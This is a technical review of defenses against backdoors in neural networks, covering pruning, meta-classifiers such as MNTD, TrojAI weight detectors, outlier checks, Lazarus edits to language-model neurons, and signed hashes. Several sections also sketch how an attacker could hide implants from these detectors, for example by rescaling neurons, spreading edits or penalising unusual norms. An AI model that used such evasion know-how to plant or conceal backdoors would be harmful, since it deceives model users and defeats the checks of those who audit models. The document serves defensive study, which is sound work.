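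The four-pixel switch shows how much this could matter. Suppose the attacker sets the stored average to 0, the stored standard deviation to 1, the scale to 1 and the shift to −1.9, so the switch works as before when the model is in use. With uniformly random pixels, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. In training, the layer divides by 0.58, so the switch opens when this sum exceeds 1.9 × 0.58 ≈ 1.1 instead of 1.9. The input's distance from the trigger now has to be less than about 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the chance of this is

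0.9⁴ / 24 ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7%, compared with 4 in a million when the model is in use. A path that is silent in use could thus fire regularly during fine-tuning. The model would misclassify some clean images as the target class, and gradient descent would weaken the path to correct this. Training also updates the stored values, which would move the switch's threshold in the finished model.

This explanation is a conjecture based on the arithmetic. A simple test would be to repeat the fine-tuning once with batch normalization fixed at its stored values and once without weight decay. If DFBA survived one of these runs, the setting changed in that run would be what had removed it. Until then, it is safer to read Proposition 3 as applying only to networks whose neurons behave the same way in training and in use.

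### Why pruning works on many poisoned models

Attackers who poison training data have mostly tried to hide the trigger from people looking at the images, or to make triggered images produce internal features similar to those of clean ones. Xu and colleagues call these input-space and feature-space stealthiness, and argue that neither hides a backdoor in parameter space (the weights themselves), because the model still needs some neurons that react strongly to the trigger.

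To check this, they ranked neurons by how much adding the trigger changed their output and deleted those above a threshold. For each of the ten attacks in this experiment, at least one threshold removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. The neurons behind these backdoors are therefore largely separate from those the model needs for its normal task, so a pruning method that finds them without knowing the trigger can delete them with little loss of accuracy.

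Making the trigger less visible can make the backdoor easier to prune. After the four pruning methods, the average attack success rate was 2.6% for WaNet, which warps the image too slightly for people to notice, and 33.9% for BadNets, which uses an obvious patch of pixels. Xu and colleagues suspect that a fainter trigger forces the network to rely on stronger internal features to reach the target class, which makes the neurons involved stand out more.

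Clean fine-tuning gives similarly mixed results for poisoned models. With only 1% of the training data, plain fine-tuning lowered WaNet's success rate to 1% but left Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, at 99.6%. The optimism of Truong and colleagues in 2020 therefore holds for only some poisoning attacks. FT-SAM did much better, with no trained attack in the comparison keeping a success rate above 24%. Unlike plain fine-tuning, it makes use of the observed tendency of backdoor neurons to have large weights.

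Xu and colleagues' attack, Grond, avoids having such neurons by spreading the backdoor through the network during training. When they deleted the neurons that reacted most to Grond's trigger, clean accuracy fell too. Grond's success rate averaged 87–93% after the pruning methods and 85–93% after the fine-tuning methods, depending on how much of the data they poisoned. When they left out the step that spreads the backdoor, Lipschitz pruning or FT-SAM could remove it.

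So the difficulty of removing a backdoor seems to depend more on how it is distributed among the neurons than on whether training or editing put it there. DFBA puts the whole backdoor in one neuron per layer and is easy to prune unless the attacker adapts it. Grond comes from training and is hard to prune. The handcrafted backdoor falls between them, altering a few filters and a small share of the neurons in each fully connected layer. Xu and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so their results don't show whether the newer pruning methods would remove it.

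## Meta-classifiers and the assumption that new trojans resemble old ones

Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning each look for a trace that their designers chose in advance. A meta-classifier instead learns what to look for from examples. The defender collects many models, some clean and some backdoored, and trains a classifier that takes a whole model as input and predicts whether it has a backdoor. The examples determine which backdoors the meta-classifier can recognize, and the backdoored ones usually come from poisoned training.

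Some meta-classifiers analyze a model's outputs and others analyze its weights. An implant such as DFBA may leave no sign in the outputs the defender sees. The edit is always present in the weights, but a meta-classifier trained on other backdoors may not be sensitive to it.

### How MNTD learns from other models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which reads only outputs. (They are not the group behind the Grond attack, despite the shared surname.)

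The defender needs a small clean dataset for the suspect model's task. In the experiments, the defender had 2% of the original training set, while the attacker had 50%. The defender uses its dataset to train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones, both called shadow models. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights.

For each backdoored shadow model, the defender draws a random attack of the form

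x' = (1 − m)x + m((1 − α)t + αx)

Here m is the mask, t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. With α = 0, this is the patch formula Hong and colleagues use. The defender also randomly picks a target class and a share of examples to poison, between 5% and 50%, then trains a model on the poisoned data. For images, about four in five triggers were squares of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels with random colors and positions, and the rest were faint patterns over the whole image. The resulting models therefore have many different triggers, but all their backdoors come from training on poisoned data.

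Next, the defender feeds the same ten inputs, called queries, to every shadow model. If the task has ten classes, each model returns 100 numbers, and a small two-layer network learns to turn them into a score for how likely the model is to have a backdoor.

Random queries work fairly well, but backdoored models behave like clean ones on most inputs, so MNTD tunes the queries. They start as random noise, and gradient descent adjusts their pixels and the meta-classifier's weights together to reduce the meta-classifier's mistakes on the shadow models. To check a suspect model, the defender only has to run the ten tuned queries through it. For handwritten digits, the preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each check took less than 3 milliseconds.

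### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar backdoors

Xu and colleagues measured MNTD's performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. In 2019, MNTD averaged 97% over nine combinations of task and attack, ranging from 89.2% for movie reviews to 99.99% for faint triggers on digits. The shadow models didn't have to be good classifiers. On CIFAR-10 they were only 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the suspect models, and MNTD still reached an AUC of 92% to 95%.

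A detector with an AUC of 97% can still miss many backdoors if the defender tolerates few false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean models would catch only about 63% of backdoored ones.

MNTD also did well on several kinds of backdoor missing from its training set. For triggers such as a heart, an apple or a watermark, the AUC was 97% to almost 100% on digits and 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10. For backdoors that shift every class to the next one instead of sending everything to a single target, the AUC was at least 98.6%. MNTD did less well on unfamiliar network designs, with an AUC between 81% and 90% when the defender trained on five designs and tested on a sixth, using pictures of cats and dogs, although this experiment used far fewer shadow models.

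The closest Xu and colleagues came to testing an implant was their "parameter attack", which MNTD detected with an AUC of 99.99% on digits and 98.9% on CIFAR-10. Although they describe this attack as directly changing a trained model's parameters, the attacker does so by reconstructing inputs from the model, adding a trigger to them and retraining. Gradient descent still forms the backdoor, so we can't infer from this result how MNTD handles weights set by hand.

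MNTD's successes all involve trained backdoors, which may help explain them. Sun and Agarwal found in 2020 that such backdoors often respond to patterns other than the attacker's trigger, so a noisy query could partly activate one without containing the trigger. This possible explanation would not extend to a switch that responds to almost nothing except its own trigger.

A defender could try to avoid the problem by learning only what clean models look like and flagging anything else. Xu and colleagues also tested this approach, and its AUC was almost 100% on one version of an electricity-use task, but only 62% for patch triggers on digits and no better than guessing for movie reviews. Much of MNTD's accuracy therefore comes from its examples of backdoored models.

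### When no query opens the path

According to Proposition 1 of Cao and colleagues, a defense that uses only a classifier's outputs gives the same result for a DFBA model as for the same model with the backdoor path pruned, if none of the defense's inputs activates that path.

In that case, MNTD's meta-classifier receives the same 100 numbers from both models and must return the same score. More shadow models or a larger meta-classifier would not help, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the two models. The proposition doesn't guarantee a verdict of "clean", because if MNTD raised a false alarm on the pruned model, it would flag the DFBA model too.

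In 2024, Cao and colleagues tested MNTD on ten DFBA models, five for each of two architectures, and reported a detection rate of 0%. This agrees with the proposition, but the sample is small. A detector that caught a quarter of such models would miss all five of one architecture about 24% of the time and all ten about 6%. The detection rate also isn't comparable to MNTD's AUC of 97%, because it depends on the threshold. A backdoored model could score higher than most clean ones and still fall below it.

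MNTD's queries also may not meet the proposition's condition. The counts that showed almost no activations came from clean test images, whereas the queries start as Gaussian noise, which has no upper or lower limit. Lemma 1 assumes that every pixel is within its normal range. Outside that range, one very large pixel can make up for a mismatch elsewhere.

The four-pixel switch opens when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ exceeds 1.9. If each pixel of a query were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this sum would have a standard deviation of 2. A query would then open the switch about 17% of the time, and at least one of ten queries would open it about 85% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, the chance per query would be about 0.08%, still far above the 4 in a million for uniformly random pixels. These figures apply only to the starting noise, because tuning then changes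 the queries.

The 0% result could therefore have occurred because no query opened the path, or because some did but the meta-classifier didn't detect the backdoor from the resulting outputs. Recording the switch's activation on the ten queries would show which happened.

An attacker who trains a backdoor can also evade MNTD, but needs to know more about it. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier and adds MNTD's score to the training loss, training the model to appear clean to MNTD. This attack always succeeded. They then gave the meta-classifier secret random weights and tuned only the queries, which restored the AUC to between 76% and 97%. Secrecy offers less protection against DFBA, because the attacker never uses the queries. New random weights would help only if they led to queries that happened to activate the backdoor switch.

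Proposition 1 doesn't cover Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoor, whose neurons fire on some clean inputs. The backdoored model's outputs could contain a usable sign of the backdoor, but a meta-classifier trained on poisoned models would not necessarily detect it.

### Reading weights instead of outputs

The largest body of results on weight-based detection comes from TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the program's final results. In each round, the organizers released some models labeled as clean or trojaned, teams built detectors, and the organizers tested the detectors on models they had kept back.

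One approach is to train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on summaries of a model's weights. For each layer or channel, the defender computes statistics such as the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation, along with singular values, which describe how strongly a layer can stretch its input in different directions.

Another approach uses the weights themselves. The defender writes all of a model's weights as one long list T and fits a logistic regression,

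p = 1 / (1 + e^−(W·T + b))

where p is the estimated probability of a trojan. The vector W contains one coefficient for each weight in the model, so the classifier computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold.

A model can have millions of weights, while the training set may have only a few hundred models, so the defender first reduces the number of weights to consider. They fit a separate classifier to each tensor (a block of weights, such as those of one layer), keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned models, and then select the 1,000 most informative weights within them. They also rescale each tensor to a common average and spread (tensor normalization) and may subtract a reference model's weights to leave only the differences.

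Proposition 1 doesn't apply to either approach. Any weight the attacker alters is in the file, however the path behaves on clean inputs. But the detector can still miss the edit if that part of the file was never informative in its training examples.

### A linear rule and an edit to five weights

Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and the defender subtracts a reference model's weights from them. In clean models, the differences are random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Poisoned training also shifts every weight by 0.001, always up for some weights and always down for others. Each shift is a tenth of the normal variation, so no single weight reveals the backdoor.

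A linear rule can add up these small shifts by giving each weight a coefficient of +1 or −1, depending on which way poisoning moves it. For clean models, the total averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. For poisoned models, it averages 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. With a threshold of 5, the rule makes almost no mistakes on either group.

Now an attacker takes a clean model and changes five weights by 0.5 each. Each change is 50 times the normal variation, but together they can add at most 2.5 to the total, and they may cancel each other out or lower it. The edited model's total will nearly always stay below 5, so the rule will classify it as clean.

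A defender who looked at the largest difference would easily spot the edit, since that difference is about 0.04 in a typical clean model and about 0.5 in this one. The rule misses the edit because poisoned training hardly changed the largest difference in the examples, so a classifier trained on them would not learn to use it.

Keeping only the most informative weights makes this problem worse. If the defender keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 weights, the selection misses all five edited weights about 59% of the time, assuming the edit is unrelated to the selection. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, so a random selection of 1,000 parameters would include an altered one about 0.2% of the time.

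Real detectors use more information than this linear rule. The summary statistics used in TrojAI include the maximum, which would rise sharply in the example. But a random forest classifies a model by comparing its features with thresholds learned from the training models. If the maximum didn't help to separate those training models, the forest may not use it, however extreme its value in the suspect model.

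### What the TrojAI detectors achieved

Reese and colleagues report the following AUCs, shown here on a scale from 0 to 1. A dash means they give no figure for that method.

| Task and round | Summary statistics | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, round 10 | – | 0.96 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | – | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, rounds 12, 17 and 18 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | – |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
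| Reinforcement learning, round 14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 16 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Both methods often did very well, but the linear rule scored 0.96 in one object-detection round and near chance in another. Another team's detector scored 0.93 in the latter round, so the models did contain a usable sign of the trojans. Qiu and colleagues had found Neural Cleanse similarly uneven when they changed the network. Detection also became harder as models grew, which Reese and colleagues attribute to larger models having more room for many small changes.

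The linear rule depends on the suspect model's weights being laid out in the same way as those of the training examples. In most of these rounds, models started from public pretrained weights, so weights at the same position in two files usually had the same role. Models trained from different random weights don't line up, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. On such models from a 2022 competition, the linear rule's AUC was 0.54 for digit classifiers and 0.44 for traffic-sign classifiers.

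Sorting the weights within each tensor by size removes the effect of this arbitrary order. It raised the two figures to 0.87 and 0.90, but it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one network type in round 11, where the positions had been useful. Sorting also hides any rearrangement of a tensor's existing weights from the detector. An attacker could therefore evade it by building a backdoor purely from such rearrangements, though it isn't clear that this is practical.

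Changing the trigger caused less trouble. With sorted weights, in the best case, a detector trained on models with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, reached an AUC of 0.99 on models with the other. Both groups of models got their backdoors through training, so this result, like MNTD's on unfamiliar triggers, shows that a detector can generalize to a new trigger but not that it can generalize to a new way of making backdoors.

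Reese and colleagues describe methods that edit a language model's weights directly with a formula, including BadEdit, which needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. But they don't name any round that used these methods. The image, text and malware trojans whose construction they describe came from poisoned data, the reinforcement-learning trojans came from altered observations and rewards during training, and all the large-language-model rounds used fine-tuning. The high AUCs therefore appear to concern trained trojans only, and citing them as evidence that weight analysis finds direct edits would be a mistake.

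### Adding implants to the training set

Xu and colleagues anticipated that new trojans might not fit their formula, and wrote that a defender can add them to the training set. For some trojans, this would be quick. Cao and colleagues needed about 0.065 seconds to insert DFBA into a ResNet-18, so a defender with 2,048 clean models could implant all of them in a little over two minutes. Training the same number of poisoned digit classifiers for MNTD took almost seven hours.

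More examples alone don't solve the problem for an output-based detector. If no query opens the paths in the new models, those models produce the same outputs as pruned models. The meta-classifier could at most learn to recognize the small loss of function that pruning causes, and it would then also flag models whose owners had pruned the same neurons for legitimate reasons.

Tuning the queries wouldn't readily fix this either, because a closed switch provides no gradient to tune them with. Even a defender who knew the recipe would struggle to include every possible trigger in the queries. A 4×4 black-and-white trigger has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns. Ten queries of 28×28 pixels contain 6,250 windows of that size, so even if every window were different, they would cover less than 10% of the patterns. A 2×2 trigger has only 16 patterns, which would easily fit into one query. These figures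 assume a convolutional switch that needs a nearly exact match and queries that stay within the normal pixel range.

Including implants in the training set could help a weight-based detector a great deal, but only if its features can reveal them. In the example with 10,000 weights, suppose the defender adds thousands of models in which five randomly chosen weights have moved up or down by 0.5. The average change at any one position is still close to zero, so a linear rule has no consistent direction to learn, however many examples it receives.

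If the defender sorts the differences first, the largest always appear at the ends of the list, and the same linear rule can learn to rely on those positions. An attacker might respond by spreading the change over more weights so that none stands out. With a ReLU network, the attacker can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10, which changes the detector's input while leaving the model's outputs exactly the same.

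The defender can also add rescaled copies and the adapted versions of DFBA, and each addition covers one more known method. It is still unclear whether the detector would recognize a method that nobody has added. A useful test would be to train it on poisoned models and DFBA, try it on handcrafted backdoors, and then repeat this with each type left out in turn. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with network designs, and the AUC fell to between 81% and 90%.

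Building such a training set becomes more expensive as models grow. The defender needs many clean models of the same type as the suspect model, and Reese and colleagues note that training even the smaller language models in TrojAI from scratch was too expensive. Some later TrojAI rounds gave teams only one clean and one poisoned model, to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new model type from very few examples.

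## Inspecting a single checkpoint for edited weights

A meta-classifier usually needs many example models, but a defender who has only the suspect file can look for weights that seem out of place, usually by comparing each weight or neuron with others in the same layer. Finding no outliers means the model is clean only if every edit would have produced one.

### Outliers among weights and among neurons

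The simplest test looks at one weight at a time. If a layer's weights have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the defender computes

|w − μ| / σ

for each weight w and flags large values. Some large values occur by chance. In a layer of 256 neurons with 256 inputs each, about four of the 65,536 weights would lie more than four standard deviations from the average if they followed a bell curve. A threshold of six would avoid nearly all such false alarms.

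A second test looks at whole neurons. It measures the length, or norm, of a neuron's list of incoming weights,

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₅₆²)

and compares it with the norms of the other neurons in the layer.

Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 0.05. An ordinary neuron has a norm of about 0.05 × √256 = 0.8, and if the weights are independent, the norms have a standard deviation of about 0.035. Now suppose an attacker sets 20 of one neuron's weights to 0.2. Each edited weight is four standard deviations from the average, so the first test misses it. But the neuron's norm rises to about 1.18, nearly 11 standard deviations above the average norm. If the attacker instead changed a single weight to 0.5, the first test would give a score of 10 and the second about 4.

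Real neurons are less uniform than this because training gives some of them much larger weights than others. If the norms in this layer had a standard deviation of 0.2, the neuron with 20 edited weights would be only 1.9 standard deviations above average. A defender who set the threshold low enough to flag it would also flag about seven of the 256 neurons in a clean layer.

### Edits within the ordinary range

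Hong and colleagues expected defenders to look for outliers. They describe earlier attacks as either making small changes to many weights or greatly increasing a few, and they kept their own edits between these extremes. They kept the weights of a handcrafted filter between the layer's existing minimum and maximum, and in fully connected layers they let no edited weight exceed the largest existing one.

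To test whether this was enough, they plotted histograms of the weights in two layers of a fully connected house-number classifier. They chose this one because the edits made up a larger share of its parameters than in any other model. The weights in the clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions all closely followed a bell curve, and they concluded in 2022 that a defender would struggle to identify the handcrafted model this way.

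A histogram is a weak test, though, because it combines all the weights in a layer and can't show whether the large ones are concentrated in a few neurons. In the example above, the 20 edited weights make up 0.03% of the layer and would be invisible in a histogram. Hong and colleagues make their edits as large as the limit allows so that the backdoor can withstand noise, which could give the edited neurons unusual norms. They don't report a test of individual neurons, and no later study appears to have run one on handcrafted models.

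They tested two ways of disrupting the backdoor without locating it. A defender can add random noise to every weight, which should drown out small edits, or clip the weights to a narrower range, which should shrink large edits. For each method, they increased the disturbance until the model's accuracy had fallen by 5%, then measured the attack success rate. They repeated this for 15 combinations of network, dataset and trigger.

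With noise, the attack success rate was at least 98% in every combination. The example suggests that noise changes the edited weights' combined effect too little to stop the attack. If all 20 edited inputs have an activation of 1, together they contribute 20 × 0.2 = 4 to the neuron's sum. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as the layer's ordinary weights, would typically change that contribution by only 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22.

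Clipping worked slightly better than noise. The attack success rate ranged from 86% to 100% and was below 98% in ten of the 15 combinations. The paper's main text reports a rate of over 98% for both defenses, but its appendix supports this only for noise. Clipping never came close to removing the backdoor, because a limit low enough to affect the edited weights also affects ordinary weights of the same size.

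Hong and colleagues also tried a published detector that needs no data. It failed to flag their handcrafted CIFAR-10 models, but they don't say how many models they tested.

### The weights DFBA needs

DFBA seems much easier to find by this kind of inspection, though this is an inference from the way it builds its path. Cao and colleagues designed DFBA to evade tests of behavior, and none of the six defenses in their 2024 experiments searches directly for outlying weights.

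The most obvious sign is the number of zeros. Each later neuron on the path depends only on the previous one, so in a fully connected layer with 256 inputs, 255 of the neuron's weights are exactly zero. Ordinary training almost never produces this. Deliberately pruned models also contain many zeros, so a defender would need to rule out pruning.

The remaining weight is probably large, because the path amplifies the signal about a thousandfold by default. If the amplification were spread evenly over 16 layers, each layer would multiply the signal by about 1.54. In a layer like the one above, a weight of 1.54 is 31 standard deviations from the average. Batch normalization could supply some of the amplification, but the defender can inspect its parameters too.

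In the output layer, DFBA connects one neuron to the target class with a weight of γ and to every other class with a weight of −γ. In a ten-class model, that neuron would then have ten outgoing weights of exactly the same magnitude, which training is very unlikely to produce.

The version adapted to pruning may need even larger weights. Suppose its first neuron has an activation of 1 on clean inputs and 100 on triggered ones, as in the earlier pruning example. With a 4×4 grayscale trigger and pixel values between 0 and 1, the trigger can change the neuron's sum by at most the combined size of the 16 weights on those pixels. A difference of 99 therefore requires an average weight size of at least 6.2, or about 124 standard deviations in the example layer. An attacker could start with a smaller difference and widen it in later layers, but that would require unusual weights or biases there.

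The closest published test of this inference is Lipschitz pruning, which removed DFBA in the comparison by Xu, Koffas and colleagues. The version of DFBA that evades this pruning amplifies the signal mostly in the output layer. But if the signal is still 0.1 when it reaches that layer, the output weight must be about 100 to raise the target class's score by 10 points. A defender who also examined the output layer should notice a weight that large.

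To hide DFBA from a weight check, the attacker could replace the zeros with small random values and use several path neurons with smaller weights. The path would then receive input from the rest of the network, so it would be harder to keep inactive on clean inputs, and the guarantee against fine-tuning would no longer apply. These changes could make the backdoor easier to find or remove by other means.

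### Three sets of weights per neuron

Language models give the defender more to compare. In a transformer, each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the models that Zeng and colleagues studied, each of these neurons has three sets of weights, called the gate, up and down weights. If h is the list of numbers entering the block, g the gate weights and u the up weights, the neuron's activation is

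a = silu(g·h) × (u·h)

where g·h and u·h are weighted sums and silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The neuron multiplies its down weights d by a and adds the result to a running list of numbers, from which the model predicts the next token.

The Lazarus attack rewrites all three sets of weights in a few neurons of the last MLP, usually one neuron for each token of the attacker's command. It selects neurons that hardly affect the model's ordinary predictions. On normal inputs, the gate's sum is strongly negative, so the neuron contributes almost nothing. When the trigger is present, the neuron must contribute enough to make the model output its token.

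This requirement limits how well the attacker can hide the edit. Since silu(z) is never larger in size than z, the neuron's contribution satisfies

‖a d‖ ≤ ‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ‖h‖²

Suppose ‖h‖ is 10 and forcing a token takes a contribution of length 50. The product of the three weight norms must then be at least 50 / 10² = 0.5, so the attacker can make one set of weights smaller only by making another larger.

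Zeng and colleagues prove a related lower bound for a complete edit with one neuron per token, if the neurons' contributions are strong and sufficiently independent. If every ordinary neuron has a product below that bound, a threshold finds exactly the edited neurons. The defender has to measure whether ordinary neurons stay below it.

### Audits by two language models

Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of finding Lazarus edits without a clean copy, using 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. In the first, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect the files. Each audit covered one checkpoint in a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditor could analyze the weights and run the model, but had no reference weights, attack code or hints about the trigger or the location of the edit. It had to label the checkpoint tampered, clean or undecided.

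| Auditor | Actual state | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited (114) | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited (103) | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited (114) | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited (103) | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found 73% of the edits with one false alarm, but it never labeled a checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 often did, including 47 checkpoints that had been edited. If 1% of the checkpoints on a public hub carried such an edit, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower the probability of an edit from 1% to about 0.4%. A "tampered" verdict from either model is much stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

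An earlier, exploratory audit produced a more impressive result, but it deserves less weight. A Claude Opus 5 session found all seven edited neurons in a checkpoint and recovered the attacker's output, although an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. A second session, given the same instructions and the unedited model, mistook a natural feature of the network for tampering.

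### A detector with five features

The second method calculates five numbers from each checkpoint and combines them with logistic regression. Two of the numbers use the gate, up and down norms of every neuron in the last MLP. The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of each neuron's three norms and finds the neuron whose total differs most from the rest of the layer. Rank agreement ranks the neurons separately by each norm and checks whether any neuron is near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

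The other three features are based on the attack's design and use only the neuron with the largest down norm. They measure whether its gate and up weights point in the same direction, whether its down weights favor a particular token, and how unusual its down norm is.

Zeng and colleagues fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66.

| Features | Edited checkpoints flagged (of 35) | Unedited checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
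|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 30 | 10 |
| Both norm features | 32 | 10 |
| Gate and up alignment | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | 27 | 3 |
| Down norm | 25 | 5 |
| All three design features | 28 | 3 |
| All five features | 32 | 3 |

Achieving both the 91.4% detection rate and the 9.7% false-alarm rate therefore requires all five features. The norms alone find just as many edits but flag almost a third of the unedited models. Knowledge of the attack was important for reducing these false alarms. Even the norm features came from consulting a language model that had information about the attack's code, so the experiment doesn't show how well a defender would do against an unknown edit.

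The test set is also small. With three false alarms among 31 unedited models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. Even at the observed 9.7%, false alarms would be a problem on a public hub. If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were edited, the detector would flag about 91 of them, along with about 958 unedited ones.

The 114 edited checkpoints come from only three base models and two types of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination. The random split put closely related versions in both the training and test sets. The unedited checkpoints come from many models, so the detector could partly have learned to recognize the three base models instead of the edits. A better test would exclude one base model from training and then check whether the detector could distinguish its edited versions from the original.

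### Matching the statistics

Zeng and colleagues note that they tested the detector only on the kind of edit they studied. They didn't test it against an attacker who changes the edit to avoid the five features, though some such changes look easy to make.

The rescaling trick for ReLU networks also works here. The attacker multiplies a neuron's up weights by 10 and divides its down weights by 10. The neuron may then no longer have the largest down norm, so the three design features would be computed from a different neuron. Rank agreement can change too. Only the three-projection sum is unaffected, and on its own it flagged 14 of the 31 unedited test models. The defender could check the alignment of every neuron, but this risks more chance matches.

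The attack may not need the alignment between gate and up weights either. The alignment arises because the formula for the initial edit sets both in the same direction. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues skipped the formula and trained the selected neurons from their original weights. For two of the base models, the attack still succeeded on new tasks 78% to 98% of the time. The detector's test set did not include these edits.

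The product of the norms is harder to disguise, but the attacker can divide a contribution among more neurons. If ten neurons share it equally, each needs only a tenth of the product. The last MLP of the 8-billion-parameter model has more than 12,000 neurons to choose from. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons to make one backdoor work with several agent programs, but they didn't run the detector on the result. They also point out that their bound weakens as the number of neurons grows, but they don't show that actual detection rates fall.

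Since Lazarus already refines its edits with gradient descent, an attacker could add a penalty for unusual norms to the training loss. This would probably reduce the attack's success rate or disturb ordinary predictions more, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Until someone measures this, a clean result from such a detector is evidence only against edits similar to those it was fitted to, made by an attacker who wasn't trying to match the statistics it checks.

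## Comparing weights with a trusted reference checkpoint

A defender who has only the suspect file must guess which weights have been tampered with. A reference checkpoint, a copy of the model they have independent reason to trust, gives them something to compare it with. Comparing hashes shows whether the two files are identical, and if they aren't, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which weights differ. Neither check shows whether the difference contains a backdoor, and determining that is the hardest part when someone had a legitimate reason to change the model.

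### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. So if a defender has the correct hash of a clean release and the download's hash matches it, this shows that the download is identical to that release, bit for bit.

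An attacker who uploads an edited model can post the edited file's hash on the same page, so matching that hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the attacker computed the hash.

A digital signature helps establish where the hash came from. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and users can check the signature without that key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that does this for models of any size and format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool writes a manifest listing the path and hash of every file in the model's folder. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalog since March 2025. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that users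 still have to check such signatures manually when they download a model.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and wrapper code, which developers often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent that attack.

Even a complete signature doesn't show how the model behaves. It protects against someone who edits a public model and uploads it again, provided the user insists on the original publisher's signature. But a dishonest training service can sign its edited model with its own valid key, and an employee can insert a trojan into the weights before the company signs them.

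### Measuring the difference

If the hashes don't match, the defender can compute the weight diff,

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

for each tensor. The simplest summary is the number of entries that aren't zero. Another is the norm of all the entries together, which measures the total size of the change.

The defender can also calculate the norm of each row separately. In many layers, a row contains one neuron's incoming weights. In a language model's embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers, a row belongs to one token. The row's z-score is

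(row norm − average row norm) / standard deviation of row norms

where the average and standard deviation cover all rows of ΔW in that tensor. Tanveer flags rows with a z-score above 3.

A spectral check tests whether the weight change, ΔW, follows a single pattern. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of patterns, ordered by strength. Within each pattern, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The rank-1 ratio is the share of the change in the strongest pattern. If only one row has changed, one pattern describes the whole change and the ratio is 1. If two rows have changed by the same amount in perpendicular directions, there are two equally strong patterns and the ratio is 0.5.

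### Three edited rows in Phi-2

Tanveer edited 6,092 of Phi-2's parameters (0.0002%), all in the embedding table and the output projection, which produces a score for each possible next token. The norm of the whole diff is 0.346. The largest single change is 0.094, while a typical one (the root mean square) is about 0.004.

Tanveer also measured the KL divergence between the edited and original models on the eight reference prompts. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, and here it averaged 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed had a divergence of 0.0566, about 3,770 times as much. These are different models, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

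Although the model's behavior had hardly changed, the diff made the edit obvious. The row check flagged three rows across both tensors, with a highest z-score of 226.27. That number seems to indicate a huge change, but the formula gives a different explanation. Suppose k of a tensor's n rows change by the same amount and the others don't change at all. The z-score of a changed row is then

√((n − k) / k)

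When only one row changes, the size of the change cancels out of the z-score formula, so a change a hundred times smaller would have the same score. Phi-2's embedding table and output projection each have 51,200 rows, and with one changed row the formula gives √51,199 ≈ 226.27, which matches the reported value. The reported score therefore almost certainly means that one row in one of these tensors changed while the other 51,199 stayed the same.

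The spectral check flagged only one of the two tensors. It probably missed the output projection, which had a rank-1 ratio of about 0.735, so more than one of its rows must have changed. The tensor with a single changed row and a ratio of 1 was therefore presumably the embedding table. Each row in these tensors belongs to one token, so the flagged rows would also give the defender a short list of tokens to test as possible triggers or outputs.

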